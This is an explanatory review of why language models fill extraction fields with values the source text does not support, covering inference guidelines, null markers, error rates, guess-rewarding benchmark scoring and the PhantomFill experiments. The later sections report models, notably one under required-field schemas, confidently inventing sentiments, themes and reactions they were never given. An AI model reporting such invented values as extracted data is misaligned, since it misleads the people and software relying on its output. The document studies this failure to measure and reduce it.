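# Unsupported values in language-model data extraction: explicit-only rules, null markers and checks against the source

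## Supported, inferred and invented values in extracted data

Data extraction means filling a fixed set of fields with values taken from a given text. For example, a museum might want the collector and date from each of a million specimen labels, or a manufacturer might want the failed part and the cause from each warranty claim. People used to do this by hand with a coding sheet, or with software built for each task. A language model, a program trained on large collections of text, can do it from a description in plain English.

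Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*, treat language-model data extraction as a measurement system. The model receives the document, a short instruction, a schema and perhaps a few worked examples. The schema lists the fields to fill, with each field's type (text, whole number, yes or no) and a description of what belongs there. The model returns one record, usually in JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name (its key) with a value, so that software can turn the record into a table row.

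A well-formed record can still hold wrong values. If a maintenance report records that a motor overheated but not why, Megahed and colleagues want the model to list the root cause as unknown. "Cooling system failure" would fit the field and sound sensible, but it would be an unsupported value because nothing in the report justifies it.

### A specimen note and seven fields

Take an invented note from a natural history collection:

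> E. alba. Edge of lagoon, 3 km N of Santa Rosa. Taken by M. Ortiz, 14 March 1987.

The schema has seven fields: species, family, locality, country, collector, collector's number (the running number that many collectors give their specimens) and date. A model might return this:

```json
{
  "species": "Eucalyptus alba",
  "family": "Myrtaceae",
  "locality": "Edge of lagoon, 3 km N of Santa Rosa",
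  "country": "Australia",
  "collector": "M. Ortiz",
  "collector_number": "1042",
  "date": "1987-03-14"
}
```

The record is valid JSON and looks finished, but the note supports only three of the seven values.

The name *E. alba* could refer to any of three species. *Eucalyptus alba* is the white gum, a tree of the myrtle family (Myrtaceae) native to Australia, Timor and New Guinea. *Eclipta alba* is a small white-flowered daisy (family Asteraceae) that grows in wet ground across much of the warm world. *Egretta alba* is an older name for the great egret, a heron (family Ardeidae). The edge of a lagoon suits the daisy and the bird at least as well as the tree. Once the model has chosen the tree, the family follows and "Australia" seems plausible too, so one guess fills three cells. Starting from the place name might instead have led to Argentina, the Philippines or the United States, all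 of which have a Santa Rosa.

| Field | Answer the note supports | How it gets there | Unsupported answer | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | E. alba | copied | Eucalyptus alba | stored knowledge |
| Family | none | | Myrtaceae | stored knowledge |
| Locality | Edge of lagoon, 3 km N of Santa Rosa | copied | Santa Rosa Lagoon | fabrication |
| Country | none | | Australia | stored knowledge |
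| Collector | M. Ortiz | light inference | María Ortiz | fabrication |
| Collector's number | none | | 1042 | fabrication |
| Date | 1987-03-14 | light inference | 1987-03-14, 09:30 | fabrication |

Copied values repeat the note's words. Lightly inferred values restate what the note says. The note doesn't use the word "collector", but the person who took the specimen is its collector, and the extracted date differs from the note's only in format. Values from stored knowledge rely on what the model learned in training. They can be correct; eucalypts, for example, do belong to the Myrtaceae. Fabricated values, such as the specimen number 1042, have no basis in the text or in stored knowledge.

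Anyone with the note can check which values it supports. It is harder to tell whether an unsupported value came from the model's stored knowledge or was fabricated. "María Ortiz" would count as stored knowledge if the training data included a botanist of that name who worked near a Santa Rosa, but the cell would look the same either way. Even confirming that the value is true would not show where it came from, since a guess can be correct.

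### Where legitimate inference ends

People disagree about whether extracted data should include inferred values. Some of the most explicit rules on inference come from open information extraction, a branch of language processing in which the program has no schema and turns each fact in a sentence into a short tuple, such as (Tokyo's population – is over – 13 million). People who build test sets for these programs have to tell annotators how much they may infer.

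It can be hard to separate what a text states from what a reader infers. The two annotators of the *WiRe57* test set (2018) reached no significant agreement under their initial guidelines. Their revised guidelines allow light inference in the form of reformulation and leave anything more to a separate program. They concede that "light" is subjective and use examples and counterexamples to show the limit. They also cite stricter earlier work. Wu and Weld (2010) wanted every relation that a text states explicitly but did not require implicit facts. Stanovsky and Dagan (2016) held that a program given "John managed to open the door" should return "managed to open" and need not return "opened".

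Lamarche and Langlais (2024) accept that inference in *BenchIEFL*, treating "Sam convinced John" as another wording of the fact in "Sam managed to convince John". They argue for including inferred facts because question answering and database building both need facts that a sentence implies but doesn't state. When they examined 50 sentences from BenchIE, an earlier test set with almost no inferred facts, they found that 26 were missing at least one fact, in many cases because of the lack of inference.

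Lamarche and Langlais's guidelines accept light inferences but not heavy ones. An inference is light if it takes no logical reflection and the fact holds as long as the sentence does. It is heavy if it takes reflection, a combination of logical steps, or knowledge from outside the sentence. "Jason Charles Beck, a Jewish Canadian musician" supports the fact that Beck is Jewish, but "Gonzales is the son of Ashkenazi Jews" does not support the same fact about Gonzales, because that inference needs knowledge of culture and heredity. The guidelines also reject generalising from a single case (a McGill-trained pianist does not show that McGill trains pianists) and applying a lower or upper limit to something for which the sentence does not directly give it. A spokesman's claim that a chemical spray is gentle supports only the fact that he made the claim.

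Gonzales is Beck's stage name, so the rejected value is true, and the example sentence about Beck in the same guidelines supports it. The value is wrong only when extracted from the other sentence.

How heavy an inference is depends on how the value is reached from the text, not on whether the value is true. If the specimen note had spelled out "Eucalyptus alba", the family Myrtaceae would have followed without any risk of error, but it would still have been a heavy inference because the step requires knowledge of botany. The boundary of "outside knowledge" is also unclear, since even reading "3 km N" as a distance north relies on a convention that the note never explains. Nearly everyone would allow that step, while many would not allow the step to Myrtaceae. Cases such as entering "wetland" as the habitat because the note mentions a lagoon fall in between. An explicit-only rule, meaning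 an instruction to extract only what the text states and to infer nothing, does not solve the problem, and read literally it would leave the collector field empty as well. A project probably does better to list the permitted steps for each field, much as the annotators of *WiRe57* fell back on examples.

Some tasks require heavy inference. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyDx*, asked models to diagnose emergency patients from the records available at admission. They first had a language model grade 242,729 recorded diagnoses against those records. It found direct support in a specific finding, such as a scan or laboratory result, for 32.7% and only indirect evidence for 37.0%, and it judged that 30.4% could not have come from the admission record. Only 43% of the directly supported diagnoses appeared in the record word for word. The rest had to be inferred from findings, and models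 without extra training on the task inferred too little, recovering 3–31% of these diagnoses compared with 37–65% of those written out. Whether a text supports a value therefore depends partly on the purpose of the extraction. For example, a pneumonia diagnosis inferred from a scan counts as correct in *EarlyDx* but would be an error in a project that counts the diagnoses doctors wrote down.

### How a true value can be an extraction error

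If the specimen really was a eucalyptus, the values "Eucalyptus alba" and "Myrtaceae" are true, and a user of the table may not see a problem with them.

One complaint is lost provenance, because nothing in the record shows that the locality came from the note and the family from the model. Museums had this problem long before language models. Groom, Dillen and colleagues (2019), in *Improved standardization of transcribed digital specimen data*, distinguish verbatim data, the literal text of a label, from interpreted data, which are easier to search and combine. The verbatim text shows how much interpretation went into the interpreted data, and a curator who finds an impossible date can usually correct it if the original wording is beside it. *The development of a digitising service centre for natural history collections* describes the same separation. TDWG, which maintains a widely used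 specimen-data standard, includes a label in its *verbatimLabel Examples* (2023) that keeps "ILL: Union Co." exactly as written.

Groom and colleagues accept inference if the record documents it. They recommend dating an undated specimen by other means, such as its collector's itinerary, and suggest a short coded list of origins for a date, ranging from verbatim transcription to biographical details and literature. A true value that a model supplies from stored knowledge does not meet this condition if it appears in the same cell and form as a copied one, because the record doesn't show that it came from outside the source.

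Classifications also change. Taxonomists moved the great egret from *Egretta* to *Ardea*, making it *Ardea alba*. In 2026 the American Ornithological Society passed a proposal to recognise the American birds as a separate species, *Ardea egretta*, and turned down a similar proposal for *Ardea modesta*. Other authorities have yet to follow. A model whose training ended before the vote would expand "E. alba" on the label of an American egret to "Ardea alba", which is now out of date for anyone who follows the Society. The daisy has a similar history, since botanists now list *Eclipta alba* as a synonym of *Eclipta prostrata*. A cell containing the expanded name does not show how old the model's knowledge is. The original "E. alba" is ambiguous, but later users can still interpret it under whatever classification they prefer.

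Inferred values can also create false agreement. If a hundred collectors each write "E. alba" in a note and a model enters the family Myrtaceae for every one, the table appears to hold a hundred independent observations of the family, but it only repeats one assumption. Statistics that treat the rows as separate evidence will overstate how much anyone knows. Groom and colleagues warn of a "self-assuring cycle of validation" if records do not flag inferred dates. Someone infers a date from a collector's route, and a later researcher uses that date to confirm the route.

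### What an empty cell can mean

For the family, the country and the collector's number, the correct output is a null marker, an agreed sign that a value is missing, such as null, NA or "not reported". An empty cell on its own is ambiguous.

The simplest case is a value that the text does not state, like the country in the specimen note. A label that reads "collector unknown" is different, because someone considered the question and recorded that they did not know. HL7, a standards body for health data, has one code, "unknown", for a value that should exist but is not known, and another, "asked-unknown", for cases in which the source was asked and did not know. A third code, "not-applicable", covers fields that have no proper value, such as wingspan for the tree.

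A value can also be present but illegible, as it would be if a water stain covered the year on Ortiz's label. Groom and colleagues propose "unknown:indecipherable" for this case and "unknown:missing" for a value that appeared to be absent. They also propose one term for data that nobody has yet tried to digitise and another for data that the provider withholds, such as the coordinates of a specimen that needs protection.

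A JSON record can contain the key "country" with the value null, or it can lack the key altogether. The two are not equivalent, according to the JSON Schema reference page on *null*. A null suggests that the model reached the field and found nothing to enter, whereas an absent key may only mean that the output broke off early or that the model skipped the field. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of extraction from PDF files, therefore tracks three states (present, null and missing), though benchmarks vary in how they score them.

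The reason a value is missing matters most to whoever has to deal with the gap. A curator might check the collector's notebook if a label has no date, or look for a better photograph if the label is illegible. If a key is missing from the output, the model needs to be run again. Groom and colleagues acknowledge that many scientists who use the data will not care about the reason. Genetic sequence databases are stricter about recording it. INSDC's *missing value reporting* asks submitters for the most specific term that fits, and ENA's *Reporting Missing Values* allows these terms only in mandatory fields that lack a true value.

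Recording a missing value as if it were a real one does more harm than any of these. Groom and colleagues call it poor practice to mark a gap in a numeric field with a zero, a negative number or a very large one. They also plotted the dates in GBIF, a worldwide collection of species records, and found a spike on the first of every month and an especially large one on 1 January, probably because some software stores a partial date as the first day of the month or year. *The promise of digital herbarium specimens in large‐scale phenology research* warns that some herbaria may enter missing collection dates as 1 January. A study of flowering times that accepted these dates would record the plants as flowering on 1 January, whenever they were collected.

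### Two error rates

An extractor can go wrong on a blank field by filling it and on a stated field by leaving it empty. Ferguson and colleagues keep these errors apart because the first may introduce false information into whatever uses the data, while the second loses true information. Each has its own rate:

- **Fabrication rate on blank fields:** the number of blank fields that the model filled, divided by the number of blank fields.
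- **Omission rate on stated fields:** the number of stated fields that the model left empty, divided by the number of stated fields.

A field is "blank" here if the text supports no value for it, and "stated" if the text gives a value or allows one by light inference. The first rate's name is slightly misleading because it counts every value entered in a blank field, including true ones such as "Myrtaceae" as well as invented ones such as "1042". A wrong value in a stated field, such as "1978" for 1987, is a separate error and counts toward neither rate.

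Suppose a set of records has 100 fields, of which the text states 70 and leaves 30 blank, and a model does this:

| | Filled correctly | Filled without support | Left empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated fields | 66 | 0 | 4 | 70 |
| Blank fields | 0 | 9 | 21 | 30 |

The model filled 9 of the 30 fields that had no answer in the text, a fabrication rate of 30%, even though the usual measures look good. Precision, the share of filled cells that are right, is 66 out of 75, or 88%. Recall, the share of stated values that the model found, is 66 out of 70, or 94%. The omission rate is 4 out of 70, just under 6%.

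Precision hides this because it depends on how many blanks the schema happens to produce. Write *b* for the share of fields that are blank, *f* for the fabrication rate and *o* for the omission rate. If the model makes no other errors,

precision = (1 − *b*)(1 − *o*) / [(1 − *b*)(1 − *o*) + *b* × *f*].

If the model's behaviour stays fixed and only the documents change, precision rises to about 97% when 10% of fields are blank and falls to about 57% when 70% are blank. A model that looks safe in a trial on well-filled forms can therefore do badly on sparse ones. Pooled accuracy has the same weakness. In 720 ratings of fields extracted from car recall notices, four reviewers working with Megahed and colleagues judged 98.6% fully correct. That result is impressive, but it does not by itself show how the models behave when a notice lacks the answer.

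The rates also depend on where the judge draws the line between light and heavy inference. If a more lenient judge accepted 5 of the 9 unsupported values as light inferences, the counts would become 75 stated fields and 25 blank ones, and the fabrication rate would drop from 30% to 16% (4 out of 25) with no change in the output. Two studies may therefore report different rates only because their guidelines differ.

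Neither rate means much without the other, because a model can avoid fabrication by leaving every field empty and avoid omissions by filling every field. Unsupported values are also harder to find than omissions. In the example, the 4 omissions are among 25 empty cells, which a reviewer can spot at a glance and check against the text. The 9 unsupported values are among 75 filled cells, with nothing to distinguish them from the supported values.

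## Theories of why a model fills a field the text leaves blank

A model that enters "Australia" as the country on the specimen note could have entered null instead. There are three main explanations for why models often don't. One is that training and testing reward guesses. Another is that the software around the model allows only answers listed in the schema, which may not include "no data". The third is that the model uses stored knowledge when the text doesn't give the value. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as factual questions and maths problems, so it bears on extraction only indirectly.

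### Scoring that rewards guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. They prove that under such grading abstention is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, because a guess can gain a point and can't lose one. They also found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests are in effect tuning them to guess.

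Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, *t*, and that graders should charge for mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score of an answer that has probability *p* of being right is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose a model is 30% confident in a guess:

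| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 − 0.70 × 1 = −0.40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.30 − 0.70 × 3 = −1.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.30 − 0.70 × 9 = −6.00 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Without a penalty, the guess scores higher than "I don't know", which earns zero points, but any of these penalties makes it score lower.

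The argument needs some adjustment for extraction because, unlike "I don't know", a null marker amounts to a claim that the text gives no value, which can be right. Suppose a test gives a point for entering null when the text leaves a field blank, and the model puts a 60% chance on the field being blank and a 30% chance on the answer being "Australia". Null scores 0.6 points on average and the guess 0.3, so ordinary right-or-wrong grading favours null. If every field in the test has an answer, null never scores and the incentive to guess returns.

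Kalai and colleagues also explain how a model can produce a plausible wrong value. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training, even if the data contain no errors. Similarly, a model can't infer the collector's number 1042 from the name M. Ortiz or the mention of a lagoon, but if it has learned what such numbers look like, it can still produce one. Kalai and colleagues don't think this makes errors inevitable in a finished system, which could answer from a fixed database and otherwise say "I don't know".

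Giving a model the source text doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a model searches for information and finds nothing conclusive, ordinary grading still rewards a guess. An extraction model is in much the same position when the document lacks the requested value.

A bigger problem with applying the theory to extraction is that it defines an error as a falsehood, whereas an unsupported value may be true. A model that is 99% sure that eucalypts belong to the Myrtaceae would clear even the 0.9 threshold and enter the family, although the note doesn't give it. A penalty would have to depend on whether the text supports the value, not just on whether the value is true. The theory also doesn't explain why a model would admit ignorance in a sentence but fill the same gap in a form. Kalai and colleagues support the theory with proofs and a survey of benchmarks,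 but they did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether the models guessed less.

### Constrained decoding without an escape value

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. In constrained decoding, software blocks every token that would break the schema. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, describe the standard method, which is to set the probability of each forbidden token to zero (masking) and then scale up the others until they add to one (renormalising). If *p*(*v*) is the model's probability for token *v*, and *A* is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

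*q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / *α* if *v* is in *A*, and 0 otherwise,

where *α* is the sum of *p* over all the tokens in *A*. Reddy and colleagues call *α* the feasible mass.

Suppose a manufacturer wants the customer's tone from each warranty claim, and one claim consists only of a part number. The field is a closed list of "mixed", "positive" and "negative". Treating each answer as a single token, the sums might look like this:

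| Answer | Model's probability | After masking, no escape value | If the list includes "no data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no data | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| mixed | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.06 |
| positive | 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.03 |
| negative | 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.01 |

The model gave a 90% probability to the right answer, but the record will probably read "mixed", with no sign of doubt. If the software always picks the most likely permitted token, this record and those of all similar claims will certainly read "mixed". Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at each step as log(1/*α*), which is about 2.3 here (using natural logarithms) and zero when the mask removes nothing. Software could store *α* next to each value as a warning, although a low *α* doesn't always mean doubt, since it can also occur when the model is likely to open with "The" but the schema requires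 a curly bracket.

Masking can do worse than this because it only checks whether each token could still lead to a valid answer. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that masking does not always give the same result as taking the model's probabilities for complete answers and discarding the invalid ones. Suppose the list has "unfavourable" in place of "negative", the model's word for missing data is "unknown", and the software splits both words after "un". The whole words still have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.90, so the token "un" has a probability of 0.91. The decoder allows "un" because it could begin "unfavourable", then blocks "known" at the next step, which leaves only "favourable". The decoder therefore produces "unfavourable", the least likely value on the list, 91% of the time, whereas discarding the invalid answers would have given it 10%.

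A forced value can also affect the rest of the record. Each field the model generates depends on the earlier ones, so once it has written "mixed", it may fill a later field for the customer's main complaint with something consistent with that value.

Studies disagree about how much enforcing an output format reduces accuracy in practice. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports 61.5% accuracy for free-form answers, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a decoder also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found nearly the reverse on 200 school maths problems, where asking for JSON reduced accuracy little or even improved it, while enforcement reduced it by 1.2 to 25.3 percentage points, depending on the model. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), enforcement barely changed the accuracy of extracted values for three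 models, with effects ranging from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.3.

I wouldn't read much about blank fields into any of these numbers.

They mostly come from questions whose answer the schema permits. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that masking generally helps in that situation, because it moves probability from invalid answers to valid ones, including the right one. But when the text leaves a field blank and the schema has no escape value, the right answer is itself invalid.

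Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, ran a test closer to the blank-field case. Models had to match a user's request to one of ten software tools, or answer "None" if no tool fitted. Lee ran each of 200 requests twice, once with a suitable tool on the list and once without. The test covered three small models in English and Korean, giving six combinations. Compared with free generation, enforcement lowered the share of correct "None" answers in four combinations, by up to 29.5 points, and did not clearly raise it in the other two. It improved the choice of tool in all six. So enforcement pushed the models towards naming a tool, even though "None" was always a permitted answer.

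Part of that effect comes from where the decoder stops the answer rather than from masking. To separate the two, Lee added a condition in which the model wrote freely but had to stop after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, the early stop lowered the score on the "None" items by 20.0 points and the restricted list raised it by 19.5, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have found almost no effect. Lee also measured how much probability the mask removed on each item, and this amount strongly predicted the damage only above about 0.48. That analysis was exploratory, but it fits the masking theory, and the warranty example, with 0.90 removed, would fall well inside the harmful range.

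Usman (2026) found in *PhantomFill* that some models ignore an escape value even when the decoder allows it, so masking can't be the full explanation. Usman suggests that developers train models to treat the schema as a hard rule and abstention as only a preference. This explanation also depends on what training rewards, which here includes obeying the schema as well as answering correctly.

### Stored knowledge where the text is silent

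Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, tested how far models rely on the supplied text when they may already know the answer. The test used 250 randomised cancer trials published in seven major journals between 2005 and 2023. Each trial had two arms and one primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to measure. Three commercial models from late 2025 had to output only POSITIVE, if the trial met its endpoint, or NEGATIVE, if it did not. The correct answer was POSITIVE for 146 trials (58.4%).

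Windisch tested each model on five versions of every trial. The first three were the title and abstract, the title alone, and the DOI alone (the identifying code that publishers attach to a paper). For the fourth, Windisch edited the abstract, and the title where necessary, to reverse the result. The fifth paired this reversed text with the original DOI. The table gives accuracy, with the reversed versions scored against the reversed result.

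| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Reversed text | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Reversed text and original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

When the abstract stated a result, the models nearly always followed it, even when it contradicted the real trial. Adding the original DOI lowered accuracy by at most one point, which is within the margin of error. At least in this task, stored knowledge has little effect when the text states a result explicitly.

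Results were different when the text did not state the answer. Windisch had to edit only 13 of the 250 titles to reverse the result, which suggests that few titles state it. Yet the models were right 79–88% of the time from the title alone, so they must have used weaker hints in the wording, remembered the trials, or both.

The DOI-only version is close to a blank field, since the code itself contains essentially no information about the outcome. The models still gave a verdict in 742 of 750 cases. Windisch set the format only through the instruction, so no decoder forced them to answer, but the instruction offered no way to abstain. It is less clear whether the models relied on memory. Always answering POSITIVE would have scored 58.4%, which is within the 95% confidence intervals for Gemini and Claude (57–69%) and just below the interval for GPT-5.2 (61–73%). A DOI can also reveal the journal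 and year, which might correlate with positive results. Windisch suggests swapping DOIs between trials, or inventing DOIs with the same prefix and year, to separate memory of a trial from such correlations.

The study suggests that, in extraction, stored knowledge matters most where the text gives no value. Stored knowledge would explain "Myrtaceae" well but "1042" poorly, and it doesn't explain why a model with nothing relevant in memory fails to abstain. The study's task had only two possible answers, so the balance could differ for names, dates or quantities.

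### What OpenAI and Google tell developers

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, which can lead to hallucinations if the input is unrelated to the schema. It suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a set sentence when this happens. The warning covers unrelated input, but in extraction a relevant document that lacks one value is probably more common.

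OpenAI's strict mode requires the schema to mark every field as required, so a developer who wants an optional field has to let it be null. The example in OpenAI's guide is a temperature unit whose type may be text or null, but whose list of permitted values contains only F and C. Under the general rules of JSON Schema, a value must satisfy both conditions, so null would fail. A developer who copies the example should check that the decoder accepts null.

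Google Cloud's *Structured output* page attributes unsupported values to the model's stored knowledge, with required fields as the trigger. Fields are optional by default, and marking one as required forces the model to provide a value. If the prompt doesn't contain enough information, the page says, the model answers "mainly based on the data it was trained on". Google Cloud recommends allowing null, which it says helps to reduce hallucinations, but gives no figure for the reduction.

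In one example, a weather forecast gives no wind speed for Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. The wind speed field is required but may be null, and the sample output has null for all three days. Humidity is optional, and the output omits the key on days when the forecast doesn't mention it. Google's *Structured outputs* guide for its Gemini models also allows null, and tells developers to check the values because output can fit the schema and still be wrong.

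### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations could all be right, since they apply to different parts of the process. In the warranty example, training would influence whether the model puts 0.90 or 0.10 on "no data", masking would remove that probability, and stored knowledge would help to decide which of the remaining values wins. An experiment would have to change one part at a time, using documents that are known to lack the value:

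| Change | If scoring is the cause | If masking is the cause | If stored knowledge is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt and schema, but no enforcement | little change | far fewer unsupported values | little change |
| Escape value allowed, and a stated penalty for wrong values | fewer guesses, starting with the least confident | the escape value alone solves most of it | confidently remembered values remain |
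| Invented names in place of real ones | guessing continues | little change | fewer values, or no better than chance |

The first comparison needs Lee's extra condition, because switching off enforcement also changes where the answer stops. The penalty test also has a weakness, because Kalai and colleagues' argument is about how developers trained the model, and a model that learned to guess may keep guessing regardless of any penalty stated in the prompt. A better test would train two copies of a small model on the same extraction tasks, one with ordinary grading and one with a penalty for unsupported values, and compare how often each fills a field the text leaves blank.

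An easier check is to record the model's probabilities just before the mask is applied. If "no data" has a probability of 0.90 but the record contains "mixed", the error comes from the decoder. If "no data" has only 0.05, the error comes from the model, and swapping in invented names would help show whether stored knowledge is responsible. This check works best with models that researchers can run themselves, because commercial services don't consistently provide these probabilities. Windisch left them out of the trial study for that reason.

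## Experiments that change the output format: required fields, null markers and escape values

In July 2026 Usman published *PhantomFill*, a test that comes close to isolating the effect of the output format. Its documents lack the information needed to answer the questions. Each model gets the same question about the same document in three formats, so any difference between its answers should come from the format.

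### Posts without replies and calls without transcripts

The main set has 40 invented social media posts on subjects such as health claims, parenting and city policy. Each post has engagement counts, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text, and the model has to say how people reacted. A second set has 20 support tickets that give the length of the call, the ticket's priority and the customer's earlier contacts, but have only a note that nobody transcribed the audio in place of the conversation. Any definite statement about the replies or the customer's words is therefore an unsupported value, and a program can count such values in JSON answers without anyone judging what is true.

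The formats differ in how easily a model can abstain:

- In prose, the model writes two to four sentences and can simply say that it has no replies to go on.
- In the schema with escape values, closed-list fields permit "insufficient_evidence", and text and list fields permit null.
- In the schema with required fields, the model must choose a sentiment from a closed list, give a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quote.

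Usman tested nine open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and four commercial ones, usually with 40 trials for each model and format. Usman also ran controls with real evidence, to catch models that abstain whatever the document contains. In these controls, posts came with three replies that agreed with each other, and tickets came with the transcript. The four commercial models filled every required field correctly on all 20 tickets with a transcript.

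The table gives the share of answers about the posts without replies that contained an unsupported value.

| Model | Prose | Schema with escape values | Schema with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
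| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Six other open models | 92–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The effect is clearest in GPT-5.5, which described the missing replies once in 40 trials when answering in prose, but every time when the output had required fields. For example, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given.

Without an escape value, a model can avoid an unsupported claim only by breaking the schema, so the column of 100% rates mostly measures whether models follow the schema.

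Usman's broader claim, that the form causes the fabrication, fits the open models less well because most of them already fabricated in prose. Three did so in every trial, so their rates could not rise. Phi-4's rate rose from 92% to 100%, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (80–97% and 91–100%). Gemma 4 e4B, which rose from 65% to 100%, is the only open model with a large and clear increase. The comparison with prose also uses two scoring methods, since a language model judged the prose and a program scored the JSON. A second judge agreed with the first on 93% of answers, which is good, but the remaining disagreement could obscure differences of a few points. GPT-5.5's jump from 0% to 100% between the two schemas doesn't have this problem, because the same program scored both.

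Eight of the nine open models almost always fabricated even when they had escape values, and some did so more often than in prose. Gemma 4 e4B fabricated in 65% of trials in prose and in 92% with a form that had an escape value in every field. Usman's claim that all nine models ignored the escape values is too strong, because Gemma 4 26B fabricated in 100% of trials without them and 60% with them. It abstained in about 16 of the 40 trials where it had them.

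### Escape values under constrained decoding

In those runs the schema appeared only in the prompt, so a model could still refuse or write something else. Usman repeated the test on five open models with constrained decoding. They fabricated in 98–100% of trials without escape values and in all trials with escape values, even though the decoder allowed them to abstain in the latter.

The five models never used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, but they used one 12 times for the field on how controversial the post was. Only two models produced these, Qwen 2.5 7B nine times and Llama 3.1 8B three times. (Usman's text counts 203 trials, while the table of results implies 200.) Usman concludes that the models detect the option but don't use it where that would mean giving up an answer. Another possibility is that a post's subject suggests a likely sentiment but gives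 less of a clue to the level of controversy. Changing the order of the fields, or allowing an escape value in one field at a time, would help to separate these explanations.

The five models did not include Gemma 4 26B, the only open model that had made real use of the escape values, because Usman's hardware could not run it with constrained decoding.

### Closed-list fields and free-text fields

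On the support tickets, GPT-5.5 repeated its earlier pattern, with 0% in prose, 0% with escape values and 100% with required fields (20 trials each). Here Usman also counted each required field separately:

| Required field | Type | Trials with an unsupported value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | list with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | free text | 0 of 20 |

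In the sentiment field, the model would report that a customer with a high-priority ticket and three earlier contacts was "frustrated". In the quote field, it wrote that no quote was available. The model can write a disclaimer in a text field but not in a closed list, so a single field can account for the entire 100% rate of unsupported values even when the other fields contain none.

Usman classes lists with a minimum length as dangerous, along with closed lists. The ticket results only partly support this, since GPT-5.5 invented complaints in 3 of 20 trials. The entries in such a list are text, so they too can hold a disclaimer.

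Disclaimers in text fields cause a smaller problem. A person understands "no quote available", but a program that counts customers with a quote will include this one unless it has been programmed to treat such phrases as missing values. The schema with escape values avoids this. GPT-5.5 with escape values was the only combination in the main test that produced neither unsupported values nor broken records.

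### Refusals that break the schema

Claude Haiku's rate with required fields was 0% because it never filled in the form. In all 40 trials, it instead explained in prose why it couldn't complete the fields honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. Software that expects JSON would treat these answers as failures, but a failed record is easier to notice than an invented sentiment. Constrained decoding would prevent prose refusals. Usman did not use it with the Claude models, so their low rates may not hold in a system that does.

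None of the three Claude models invented anything about the customers. With required fields, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose on all 20 tickets. Opus returned valid JSON in its own format, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Usman recommends training models to respond this way, since a program can at least read the output.

Sonnet invented a crowd's reactions in 90% of trials when the source didn't describe them, but it never invented a quote for a customer whose words weren't in the ticket. Usman suggests that safety training may have taught the model to avoid attributing words to an individual because doing so could be harmful, but also points out that a request for a verbatim quote makes the gap in the ticket unusually obvious. Either way, a team can't assume that a model will invent values at the same rate in different kinds of document.

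I put less weight on Usman's claim that resistance comes from training rather than size. It relies on a comparison of three Claude models, and the experiment did not vary their training. Among the open models, the only one that used the escape values much was also the largest.

### An instruction against inference

Usman also told six models not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. When models answered in prose, under an earlier version of the task, this instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null in every field, and Opus's rate stayed low with or without the instruction.

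The test had only ten trials for each model. Ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%, so the instruction could have had a modest effect that the test missed. The instruction also required a statement that the schema had no place for, so Phi-4 could follow it only by breaking the schema. A more useful test would combine the same instruction with escape values, which this part of the study did not do.

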